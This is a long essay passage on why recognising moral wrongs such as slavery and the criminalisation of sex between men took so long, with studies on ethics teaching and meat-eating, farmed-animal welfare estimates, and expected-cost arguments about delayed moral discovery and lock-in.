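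Brown doesn't think ignorance explains why a campaign against slavery took so long to form. In his view, it takes little insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and almost every ethical tradition had described slavery as in some way against nature. Eighteenth-century Britons who learned how the slave trade worked were often horrified but did nothing. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery while the British blamed American planters, which Brown takes as a sign of guilty consciences on both sides. He compares these people to meat-eaters today, who he says know perfectly well that what they do is cruel.

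John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", is a harder case for Brown. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a blog post about moral progress, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. Few people knew the facts better than a slave-ship captain, so Newton lacked moral judgement rather than information.

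Brown may also overestimate how many people knew slavery was wrong. Someone who finds slavery regrettable but thinks it justified has not accepted the case against it. Brown himself describes such justifications, including the claim that slaves were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. By the middle of the eighteenth century, people had come to see this claim as a convenient fiction. Rejecting it was an intellectual advance, and Brown now gives such changes in thinking more weight than he did in his book on abolition.

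On his account, though, the timing depended on politics. Everyone in the empire except the slaves benefited from slavery, and this encouraged silence. The American Revolution split the elite and made it useful for each side to accuse the other over slavery. This gave an audience to campaigners such as Thomas Clarkson, who was 27 in 1787 and hoped to make his name. The campaigners also tried to make people picture what they already knew about slavery. A diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into its hold, circulated widely, and Clarkson said it horrified everyone who saw it.

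Abolitionists lost more time after 1807 because of a mistaken forecast. They expected slavery to decline steadily once the supply of new captives stopped. When it did not, they suspected smuggling and proposed a register of slaves. They then tried to make slavery milder, and as slaveholders refused to cooperate, they called for gradual and finally immediate emancipation. A more accurate forecast might have helped them, whereas a better moral argument would have made little difference because they already believed that slavery was wrong.

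The campaign might never have happened. In its introduction to another interview with Brown, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes that lasting moral advocacy against slavery arose only once, and argues that we would expect several independent movements if abolition had been inevitable. However, a movement that succeeds and spreads leaves later ones with less to do, which weakens this inference. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791 and forced French officials to abolish slavery there in 1793, forty years before the British act. This counts against Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force.

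In the United States, more of the delay in ending slavery came after the argument against it had won support. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and all the other northern states had acted by 1804. Yet the number of enslaved people in the country grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Williams points out that Congress passed the Corwin Amendment as late as 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Legal slavery ended in 1865, after the Civil War. Cuba abolished it in 1886 and Brazil in 1888, two hundred years after the Germantown protest.

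Abolition left open what would replace slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour, and how freed people helped shape the meaning of freedom by contesting their terms. Many people remained in conditions close to slavery after abolition, because Southern states passed laws that pushed freed people into labour contracts and later leased convicts to plantations and mines.

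### Sex between men

The English Parliament made sodomy a capital crime in 1533. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that there was no good reason to punish it. He examined the harms that people attributed to it, such as weakening men, reducing the population and depriving women of husbands, and concluded that none justified a penalty. He argued that the participants got pleasure from it and injured nobody. Bentham feared for his reputation and never published the essay. It first appeared in full in 1978.

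England hanged two men for sodomy in 1835, the last to die under the law. Parliament replaced the death penalty with imprisonment in 1861 but extended the criminal law in 1885 to cover any "gross indecency" between men. In Germany, Karl Heinrich Ulrichs began publishing pamphlets defending love between men in 1864. In England, Edward Carpenter's *The Intermediate Sex* went on public sale in 1908. A government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private sex between consenting men in 1957, and campaigners founded a society the next year to press for the change. Parliament made it for England and Wales in 1967, but only for men over 21, and did not equalise the age of consent until 2001.

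England and Wales partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, before most people accepted that there was nothing wrong with homosexuality. In the 1987 British Social Attitudes survey, 64% of respondents still said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. The Wolfenden committee, which had recommended the reform, argued that private morality was not the law's business, and people could agree with this while disapproving of homosexuality. France had dropped sodomy from its penal code in 1791 without a mass campaign.

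Sometimes a change in law changes what people believe. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This is a reason not to assume that people must accept a moral change before the law imposes it, although the same kind of pressure would work just as well for spreading a false belief.

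Slow discovery probably explains more of the delay in ending the punishment of sex between men than it does for slavery. Most Victorians seem to have thought the punishment right, and there is little sign that they felt guilty about it. The people best placed to correct them could not speak up without confessing to a crime. Factual errors also contributed, because psychiatrists classed homosexuality as an illness. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts who examined the personality tests of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men could not tell the two groups apart. The American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis in 1973.

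### How long the stages took

The table uses the founding of an organised campaign as a rough marker of acceptance, because there were no opinion polls for most of the period.

| Practice | Early clear argument | Organised campaign | Main change in law | Argument to campaign | Campaign to law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in British colonies | 1688 | 1787 | 1833 | 99 years | 46 years | 145 years |
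| Slavery in the United States | 1688 | 1775 | 1865 | 87 years | 90 years | 177 years |
| Punishing sex between men, England and Wales | about 1785 | 1958 | 1967 | 173 years | 9 years | 182 years |

All three totals are between about 150 and 200 years, but the starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting from Gregory of Nyssa would add about 1,300 years to the totals for slavery. Bentham's essay could hardly have persuaded anyone while it was unpublished, and counting from Carpenter's book instead would shorten the wait for an English campaign from 173 years to 50. The closing dates also make the reforms look more complete than they were, since forced labour and the arrest of gay men continued after the main laws changed.

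In each case a clear argument existed long before the law changed, and in two of the three most of that time passed before a campaign began. During that interval, some people had never heard the argument, some had heard it and disagreed, and some agreed but had no organisation to join or did not want to make the sacrifices that acting required. Earlier or better reasoning would have helped persuade those who disagreed, and perhaps those who had never heard the argument, if somebody had spread it. It would have done much less to move people who already agreed to act.

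### What drives moral change

Philosophers who study moral progress disagree about how much of it comes from reasoning. Anderson thinks that people with power over others reason badly about how they treat them, because they favour conclusions that suit their own interests. Thinking harder does not remove this bias and may only give them better excuses. She thinks it helps when the people harmed by a practice contest it, and when a society conducts "experiments in living", trying out a moral principle to see whether its members can live with the results. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. After emancipation, for example, freed people could dispute their former owners' ideas of what free labour required.

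If Anderson is right, a cleverer argument addressed to slaveholders would have achieved little. However, her main evidence comes from slavery, and the English reform of 1967 fits her account less well. A committee of establishment figures, which heard from only three openly gay men, reached the main conclusion before there was an organised campaign. Slaveholders also stood to lose fortunes, whereas legislators lost nothing by decriminalising sex between men. Bias from power may matter most where a practice is profitable, as factory farming is.

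In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher discusses slavery, the position of women and same-sex love, and argues that progress begins when others listen to people who say a practice harms them. Much past progress was haphazard because those people had to fight for a hearing. Kitcher would make the process deliberate by giving everyone affected representation in a discussion that uses the best available information and seeks an outcome all can tolerate. Reasoning has a larger role here than in Anderson's account, because somebody has to work out whose complaints are justified. Kitcher also recognises that people sometimes accept the position that harms them, so a lack of complaints does not show that a practice is harmless.

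The historical cases give some support to both accounts, and the contrast between arguing and campaigning is easy to exaggerate. Moody-Adams argues in *Making Space for Justice* that progressive social movements, from nineteenth-century abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, are themselves sources of moral inquiry. The abolitionists of 1787 collected testimony, investigated ships and answered objections, which is much of what moral discovery requires.

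Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on living conditions. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people can develop either a narrow or an inclusive morality, depending on their circumstances. Disease, violence and competition for scarce resources make people hostile to outsiders, while security, wealth and good institutions make it easier to extend concern to strangers. People in safe conditions can then notice inconsistencies in their morality and correct them. Reasoning therefore matters, but its value depends on these conditions, so a government that wanted moral progress might do better to prevent wars and epidemics than to fund ethicists. Williams, who wants faster moral discovery, cites Buchanan's earlier work on policies that might speed it up.

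British abolition only partly supports this. Fear of revolution halted the campaign in the 1790s, as Buchanan and Powell would expect, but Parliament banned the slave trade during a long war against Napoleon.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah finds that critics of duelling, foot-binding in China and Atlantic slavery had made the moral case against each practice well before it collapsed. Each collapsed when people came to see it as dishonourable. Educated Chinese, for instance, began to see foot-binding as shaming their country in the eyes of the world. The collapse could be very fast. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, nearly all girls born in 1889 had bound feet, but by 1919 families had stopped binding their daughters' feet. Appiah thinks argument is still needed to work out which practices deserve shame, since honour also supported duelling and still motivates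 the killing of women.

In a newspaper article the same year, Appiah suggested three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it. Its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral defence. Its supporters also avoid learning facts that would trouble them. He thought that prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly and damage to the environment all showed these signs.

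Slavery in eighteenth-century Britain fits Appiah's signs well, but other errors do not. Defenders of the English sodomy law made a moral argument, that the acts were sinful and corrupted society, and by the 1830s American politicians such as John C. Calhoun were calling slavery a positive good. Some acceptable practices may also show Appiah's signs. And because the signs depend on critics having already spoken, they can't be used to detect a wrong that nobody has yet questioned, which is the kind that troubles Williams most.

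### Experiments on moral argument

In historical cases, it is unclear what argument contributed, because so much else was happening at the same time. An experiment can isolate the effect of argument, at least for a small change in behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether a class on the ethics of eating meat changes what students buy. Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating about as much meat.

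The study began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. The meat group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels that argues for vegetarianism, could watch a video with footage from factory farms, and discussed the argument for 50 minutes. About a week later, 43% of them agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

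The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

Students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and the same share of voucher users in each group, 10%, bought a vegetarian or vegan item. Only 373 students used the voucher, so the test could have missed a difference of about six percentage points either way. The charity group read an article by Singer against spending on luxuries, but expressed less intention to avoid such spending than the meat group did. The researchers suggest that the argument may have backfired, or that it gave students a clearer idea of what they would have to give up.

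All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the first study were vegetarians, and their example might have mattered more than the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) describes a follow-up by the same three researchers with 730 students, most of whom had assistants who ate meat. Every student got the reading and discussion, but only half saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who did and did not see the film.

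Campus receipts were available for only 113 of these students. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of their purchases, but stayed at about 30% for 226 students who were not taking the classes. Meat's share fell by nine percentage points among students who saw the film and by five among those who did not, though the five-point drop was barely statistically significant. Students whose assistants ate meat cut back about as much as the others.

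People can believe that something is wrong and still do it. Among students who agreed that eating meat is unethical, 20% of purchases after the class contained meat, compared with 26% for the other students. Few if any became vegetarians. The researchers had hoped to follow purchases for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. In another study, economics students who heard a lecture on the health and climate effects of meat cut it from about 58% to 54% of their meals, but gradually went back to eating more within the year. Later data covering three years, however, showed a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal.

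Other experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. The 112 interventions reduced consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. If half of all meals contain meat, that is a fall of about 3.5 percentage points. Appeals to animal welfare reduced consumption by 0.03 standard deviations, less than appeals to health (0.08) or the environment (0.09). When the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the overall average dropped to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

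These numbers are uncertain. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the analysis for excluding small studies, mishandling missing data and guessing at many effect sizes. But small studies can mislead. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, showed British students a video about the environmental effects of animal farming. In an experiment with 39 participants, 73% of those who saw the video chose a meal without meat, against 29% of the control group. The effect was weaker in a second experiment with 102 participants.

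An argument might do more through politics than through shopping. Clarkson estimated that perhaps 300,000 Britons were refusing slave-grown sugar in 1792, but it took acts of Parliament to end the slave trade and slavery. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) concludes from this history that campaigners against animal farming should focus on changing institutions. In a discussion of *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a forum post about the same analysis, its lead author Seth Ariel Green notes that people will vote to ban practices whose products they happily buy. A class that shifts opinion by 14 to 17 percentage points and purchases by about seven could therefore have more effect through voting than through purchases, although none of these studies measured votes.

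### Victims who cannot speak for themselves

The remedies that Anderson and Kitcher favour, contention and listening, both depend on victims taking part. HistPhil partly credits resistance by enslaved people for the British acts, and gay men and women did much to change attitudes by living openly. Moorhouse and MacAskill credit such self-advocacy with much past progress. They also estimate that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot advocate for themselves in this way.

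Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility of digital beings whose training makes them endorse their situation, whatever their actual condition. They would be an even harder case than chickens, which struggle and cry out, and whose behaviour scientists can study for signs of pain. The digital beings would say they were content, and anyone who followed Kitcher's advice to listen would be reassured. Humans also learn to accept subordination, but some of them notice and object, whereas training could in principle ensure that no digital being did.

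Advocates have sometimes won protection for victims who cannot speak for themselves. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to end slavery. But advocates can misjudge what victims need. Brown says that the leading abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all of them expected freed people to go on working much as before, and few believed in racial equality. Former slaves could correct this themselves, at least in part, but animals cannot tell campaigners that a reform such as larger cages for hens is not enough.

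Reasoning and evidence therefore matter more for these victims than they did for most past victims. If victims cannot report the wrong themselves, other people have to infer it from biology, behaviour and moral argument, which makes it easier to miss.

### Was discovery the bottleneck?

Clear arguments against both slavery and the punishment of sex between men already existed in the final century of each practice, so discovering them was not the main obstacle. Wider acceptance took much longer. Lack of acceptance was probably the largest obstacle to ending the punishment of sex between men, because most people sincerely approved of it and fear kept opponents quiet. It is less clear how much this mattered for slavery. Acceptance of the case against slavery was still incomplete in 1750, as Newton's case shows, but by the 1790s the remaining obstacles in Britain were mostly political and economic,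 and in the United States such obstacles lasted another seventy years. How much a delay in recognising a wrong delays its end therefore varies from case to case.

Better reasoning could have shortened several of these delays, even without a new moral principle. It could have discredited the just-war excuse sooner, or shown abolitionists that ending the slave trade would not end slavery. A study like Hooker's fifty years earlier might have weakened the medical case against homosexuality. Arguments seem less likely to have persuaded planters to give up their fortunes.

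All this evidence comes from errors that somebody found, which makes discovery look easier than it is. In every case a historian can study, someone has already said that the practice was wrong. If there are wrongs that nobody has noticed, as the inductive argument suggests, their correction is delayed entirely by the failure to discover them, and none of them can appear in the sample. Theories of moral change have the same bias, because they explain how known errors ended.

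In 1850, sex between men was still illegal in England. Few respectable writers questioned the law, and the best argument against it lay unread among Bentham's papers. An English historian writing then about past moral errors would probably have left it out. From slavery and the duel alone, the historian might have concluded that people recognise wrongs quickly enough and are slow only to act on them.

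## What a delay in moral discovery costs

When people recognise a wrong later than they might have, the delay adds the harm that the practice does in the extra years. For a known wrong, we can count that harm. Nobody knows which accepted practices are unrecognised wrongs, so for these we have to calculate an expected harm, weighting the harm in each possible outcome by its probability.

### The calculation

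For a single suspect practice, the expected cost of a delay is

probability × victims per year × years of delay × pass-through

The probability is the chance that the practice is catastrophically wrong, and the victims are the people it harms each year if it is. Pass-through is the share of a delay in recognising a wrong that becomes a delay in ending it. If people recognise a wrong ten years late and therefore end it two years late, pass-through is 0.2. The total is the sum of the products for all the suspect practices.

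Williams's example has fifteen practices, each with a 5% chance of being a catastrophe. Suppose that each would have a million victims a year, which is his benchmark. For one year of delay at full pass-through, each practice adds

0.05 × 1,000,000 × 1 × 1 = 50,000

expected victims, and all fifteen add 750,000. If pass-through is 0.2, the total is 150,000. A ten-year delay costs ten times as much in either case.

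The right multiplier for a million victims is 0.75, the expected number of catastrophes among the fifteen, which stays the same even if the errors share a cause. Multiplying by 54%, the chance that at least one of the fifteen is a catastrophe, would give 540,000, which is too low because it counts only one catastrophe even where there are two or three.

A delay in moral discovery adds years to the end of a practice, so an estimate of the harm should use the number of victims in those years. In the United States, one more year of slavery would have meant another year of enslavement for about 4 million people, not for the 700,000 enslaved in 1790. Most of them would already have been enslaved the year before, so for slavery or imprisonment it is clearer to count years of suffering than new victims.

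Williams mentions a simpler calculation of this kind in a footnote, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that a one-year delay in finding a cure for old age would lead to more deaths than Canada has people. Bostrom could count the deaths directly because he knew their cause.

### What determines pass-through

Pass-through can be high even when a wrong continues long after people recognise it. Suppose that reformers always need 50 years to change the law once people have recognised a wrong. If recognition comes ten years later, so does the reform, and pass-through is 1. Pass-through is low when the end date depends on something else, such as a war or a cheaper substitute. For example, if meat grown from cells were going to replace farmed meat in 2060 whatever people believed about animals, slower recognition would delay the end of animal farming only if faster recognition would have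 ended it before 2060.

There is no historical figure for pass-through. British abolitionists relied on a political opening that the American Revolution created, so twenty more years of prior agreement that slavery was wrong might have achieved little. Pass-through was probably higher for the punishment of sex between men, because most people sincerely approved of the punishment. A delay in discovery can even postpone reform by more than its own length, if it makes reformers miss a rare opening. The 0.2 in the example is therefore only an illustration, although the total is as sensitive to it as to the 5%.

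### Farmed animals

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, 1.85% more than in 2023. The human population grew by 0.87% over the same period. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that such totals leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that farms killed 130 billion fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates that farms kill 440 billion shrimps and 472 billion insects a year, counting only black soldier flies and mealworms among the insects. The insect figure is very uncertain, with a range of 51 billion to 2.6 trillion.

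Comparing these animals with human victims requires deciding how much one animal's death counts. The table gives each practice a 5% chance of being morally wrong and shows how much harm one year of delay would do at full pass-through, measured in equivalent human victims.

| Farmed animals | Killed per year | If each counts 1/100 as much as a human | If 1/10,000 | If 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
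| Land animals | 87.9 billion | 44 million | 440,000 | 4,400 |
| Fish | 130 billion | 65 million | 650,000 | 6,500 |
| Shrimps | 440 billion | 220 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 |
| Insects | 472 billion | 236 million | 2.4 million | 24,000 |

Williams uses a weight of 1/100 in his example about pigs. At that weight, land animals alone add nearly sixty times as many expected victims as all fifteen practices in the earlier example. At about 1/5,900 they add as many as the fifteen practices, and at one millionth they add very few by comparison. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* argues that the moral scale is immense if animal suffering matters even a little ethically. That holds for most weights people would call small, but not all.

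Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* is the most detailed attempt to estimate such weights. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, measured here as a fraction of the human range. The researchers reviewed evidence on more than 90 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences are, such as how it learns and makes decisions. They assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. They reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

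For chickens, the median estimate is 0.332, but the 90% range is 0.002 to 0.869, a factor of more than 400. For black soldier flies, the median is 0.013 and the range is 0 to 0.196. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders and suggests that rejecting the assumption about pleasure and pain might lower them by about two thirds. That change is small compared with the existing uncertainty.

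These weights do not mean that three chickens are worth one person. They compare the intensity of experiences at a given moment, so they should multiply the time that animals spend alive, not the number of deaths. Suppose that farmed animals live, on average, a tenth of the way from a neutral state to their worst possible one. This tenth is an assumption, but it makes the groups comparable:

| Farmed animals | Alive at any time | Median weight | Human-equivalent years of suffering per year |
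|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | 10.1 billion | 0.332 | 335 million |
| Fish (using the weight for carp) | 223 billion | 0.089 | 2.0 billion |
| Shrimps | 230 billion | 0.031 | 710 million |
| Insects | 38 billion | 0.013 | 50 million |

Farmed insects rank first of the four groups by deaths but last by suffering. They live for only about a month on average, so far fewer are alive at any time than fish or shrimps. They still outnumber chickens, but their median welfare weight is much lower. Which count to use depends on whether the wrong is killing animals or making them suffer. Even the suffering total for insects would be far larger than any number in the fifteen-practice example. But at the low end of the welfare ranges, the total for chickens drops to 2 million and the totals for the other three round to zero.

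The second table leaves out the 5% because the weights already allow for the chance that animals feel nothing, so multiplying by 5% could count that doubt twice. That leaves the chance that it is seriously wrong to make animals suffer for food. Pass-through would reduce the totals further, perhaps by a lot, because students in the California study who agreed that eating meat is unethical kept buying it.

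Rethink Priorities forecasts that farms will kill 4.9 trillion insects in 2033, about ten times the recent figure. If so, a delay that prolongs insect farming by a year in the 2030s will kill many more insects than a year of farming does now. But the industry may not grow that fast. According to Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*, companies that received 37% of the investment have failed or are struggling.

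### Why hedging is not enough

A society that thinks many of its practices might be wrong could try to take precautions against each possible error. Williams compares this to a driver who fills the tank because there may not be enough fuel for the journey. Similarly, someone who isn't sure whether animals matter morally can become a vegan. This makes sense whether the person is unsure what animals feel or how much they must feel to matter.

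Williams thinks hedging fails as a general policy. On many issues, such as foreign wars, an error in either direction could be catastrophic. Hedges also compete for resources, since money spent on conserving the environment can't feed the hungry. Nobody can hedge against an error that nobody has thought of. The most extreme hedge would be to do as little as possible, or even to let humanity die out. Williams rejects this because some duties require us to help others, and because people who lived so cautiously would learn nothing and leave their children just as ignorant.

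These are good reasons not to rely on hedging for everything, but they don't rule it out where one error is much worse than its opposite. Vegans who are wrong about meat have given up some food they liked, while the opposite mistake may be helping to cause suffering on the scale of the second table.

### Faster inquiry and a more flexible society

Williams proposes that society prepare both to recognise the catastrophe and to end it, before anyone knows what it is.

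To recognise wrongs sooner, he wants faster intellectual progress of nearly every kind, including science, engineering and some art and literature, because these help people understand their options. But he warns that technical knowledge without moral wisdom can be dangerous, asking what Genghis Khan would have done with nuclear missiles. He also wants good ideas to spread better. Many voters and legislators reject evolution and human-caused climate change despite near agreement among experts, and in ethics even the experts disagree.

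A flexible society could then act on what it learned. Williams recommends saving for "moral emergencies" as countries stockpile supplies for war. If the United States decided to stop eating animals, for example, half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs and farmers would have to plant different crops. He also criticises American towns that people can get around only by car, because they would have to be almost completely rebuilt if driving private cars turned out to be wrong. To make laws easier to change, he suggests sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it.

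Faster inquiry helps a society recognise a wrong sooner, and flexibility helps it end the wrong sooner after that. Flexibility also tends to raise pass-through, the share of a delay in discovery that becomes a delay in ending the wrong, because little besides slow discovery holds back a society that can act as soon as it recognises a wrong. Each year of slow discovery then does more harm, so the two remedies work best together.

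Williams argues that these remedies are worth "substantial, war-scale sacrifice", since it was worth fighting wars to end slavery and the Holocaust. If there were reason to think such measures would work, he would consider accepting a lower standard of living to pay for science and education, and giving up some privacy so that researchers could collect more data. He would also consider focusing medicine on keeping people productive instead of prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the old and dying, and focusing schools on the most talented children. He says he would not recommend these measures for the known benefits of progress alone.

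The comparison with war depends on assumptions that Williams does not establish. The Civil War freed about 4 million people who were known to be enslaved, whereas a programme of research and education would speed up, by an unknown amount, the recognition of wrongs that may not exist. The war killed roughly 700,000 people. In the example with fifteen practices, a programme that did as much harm would have to bring recognition forward by about 11 months to break even at full pass-through, and by nearly five years at a pass-through of 0.2. If land animals count 1/100 as much as humans, less than a week would be enough at full pass-through. It therefore matters a great deal how much such a programme would speed up recognition, which Williams leaves to sociologists to determine.

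Some of the sacrifices would also be certain to harm people. If a health service neglected dying patients' pain to pay for research, that might itself be a moral catastrophe. Williams accepts that extreme measures might later need reversing, but thinks the risk may be worth taking for a time. He compares society to a man who is becoming mentally ill and foresees that he will commit murder unless he gets help. Most people think the man has a duty to get help, even though going shopping instead would not itself be murder.

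### When a moral discovery is mistaken

In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, Danaher objects that both remedies could cause a catastrophe. He doubts that a free exchange of moral ideas reliably leads people to the truth. If people are biased towards certain moral errors, free exchange could spread those errors faster. He accepts, however, that censorship often blocks needed reforms. He also points out that many moral revolutionaries have seized power and ruined their societies, and that constitutions entrench values partly to prevent this.

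The calculation can include this objection as a chance, *q*, that a supposed moral discovery is mistaken and that acting on it does harm. Suppose that when a discovery is real, a faster process ends the wrong *T* years sooner and saves *B* victims in each of those years. When it is mistaken, society adopts a harmful reform that a slower process would have rejected. The reform then has *H* victims a year for *R* years, until people reverse it. Faster change is worth it on average if

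(1 − *q*) × *B* × *T* > *q* × *H* × *R*

and it stops paying when *q* reaches

*BT* / (*BT* + *HR*)

If a mistaken reform harms as many people a year as a correct one saves, and lasts as long as the time gained, the break-even point is 50%. In the fifteen-practice example, a 20% chance of error would then reduce the benefit of avoiding a year's delay from 750,000 expected victims to 450,000 (80% of 750,000 minus 20% of 750,000), and a 50% chance would reduce it to zero. Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

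| Yearly harm of a mistaken reform, compared with the yearly benefit of a correct one | Years gained by acting faster | Years before people reverse a mistake | Chance of error at which faster change stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Equal | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Three times as large | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| One tenth as large | 10 | 40 | 71% |

The time it takes to reverse a mistake matters as much as the harm it does each year. This supports Williams's sunset clauses and weakens the case for relying on constitutions to prevent moral errors. His example is Prohibition, which Americans wrote into their Constitution in 1919 and repealed in 1933. A supermajority requirement makes a bad reform harder to adopt, but also harder to remove. Williams thinks Congress should have given itself only the power to control alcohol by ordinary law, which a later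 majority could have changed.

The chance of error also depends on how people speed up moral discovery. Better evidence and wider criticism could make discoveries faster and more reliable, but acting on new moral ideas before anyone has tested them would raise *q*. Danaher's objection is strongest against this kind of haste, which Williams's call for a flexible society could encourage.

Danaher thinks total moral uncertainty would be paralysing. It would also give us no reason to prefer slow change. If people have some secure moral knowledge, they can use it to judge which reforms would do the most harm if mistaken. Danaher suggests giving priority to reducing suffering, since we know more about what causes suffering than about what causes joy. We would then need less certainty to justify a reform that ends a painful practice but makes life somewhat more expensive and less convenient than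 to justify one that requires imprisoning or killing people.

### Precaution before certainty

People can also reduce the harm a practice may be doing before they know whether it is wrong. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a way to do this for beings that may be sentient, by which he means capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain. He begins with Kate Bainbridge, who developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never told her about her feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she described trying to hold her breath to escape the pain of suction through her mouth. If she had felt nothing, giving her pain relief and an explanation would have wasted only a little medicine and time.

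Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about the being to design precautions. He calls it an investigation priority if the evidence falls short of this but more research might change the verdict, and if human activity affects the being. His sentience candidates include octopuses, adult insects, all adult vertebrates, and most of the familiar crabs and lobsters. He classes insect larvae only as investigation priorities, even though much of the insect farming industry raises larvae.

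A precaution must also be proportionate to the risk. Birch would leave that judgement to a democratic process such as a citizens' panel. The panel would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. He suggests several measures for such panels to consider:

- a ban on slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling animals alive without stunning them
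- a ban on octopus farming, because it is very unlikely to meet reasonable standards of welfare
- licences for companies that farm animals with no welfare rules, including insects, on condition that they sign a code of practice and pay for research where needed.

Some governments have already acted. Birch, quoted in Mind Matters' *Edge of Sentience Summarizes Research on Animals’, AIs’ Feelings* (2025), says that his team's work led the United Kingdom to include octopuses, crabs, lobsters and shrimps in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, and that a California law banning octopus farming cites that work. Insects have had less attention. *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world* (2024), an opinion article in Food Manufacture, reports that insect farming has no industry-wide welfare standards, partly because so little is known about what insects need.

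Precautions that reduce the suffering on farms by 30% also reduce the harm done by each further year of delay by 30%, at least if the suffering is what makes farming wrong. A precaution has to be paid for even if it turns out to be unnecessary. One with a 5% chance of being needed is worth having on average if the harm it would prevent when needed is more than 20 times its cost. Stunning an animal before slaughter might easily pass this test, but closing every farm might not.

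Birch's framework requires a realistic possibility of sentience, so it excludes the tiny probabilities that could dominate an expected-value calculation when multiplied by trillions of animals. The disadvantage is that a being just below the threshold may get much less protection than one just above it, though his licensing scheme reduces the gap by also covering investigation priorities.

Precautions can also be mistaken. Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a review of the book, warns that people will lose freedoms needlessly if society is too quick to accept that something is sentient. Żuradzki argues that Birch needs to say more about why failing to recognise sentience is the error to avoid, and that the answer may differ between cases. A mistaken precaution for an unresponsive patient wastes some painkillers, but one for a fetus might restrict what a pregnant woman can do, although Birch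 argues that sentience does not settle whether abortion is permissible. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* proposes changes to an earlier eight-criterion test for sentience in invertebrates so that it would produce fewer false positives.

Precautions cannot prevent every wrong. Stunning an animal before slaughter reduces its pain, but if killing it is wrong, stunning does not prevent that wrong. People can also take precautions only for beings whose interests they already suspect might matter.

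### Temporary and permanent delays

The calculation so far applies to a wrong that people eventually recognise. Lock-in, which means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot correct them, could prevent that recognition, and the delay would then last as long as the society does.

In the fifteen-practice example, a ten-year delay at full pass-through adds 7.5 million expected victims. Lock-in that kept the same practices going for 1,000 years would add 750 million. A 1% chance of such a lock-in therefore adds as many expected victims as a certain ten-year delay. By the same arithmetic, waiting ten years longer for moral discoveries would be worth it if this lowered the chance of lock-in by more than one percentage point.

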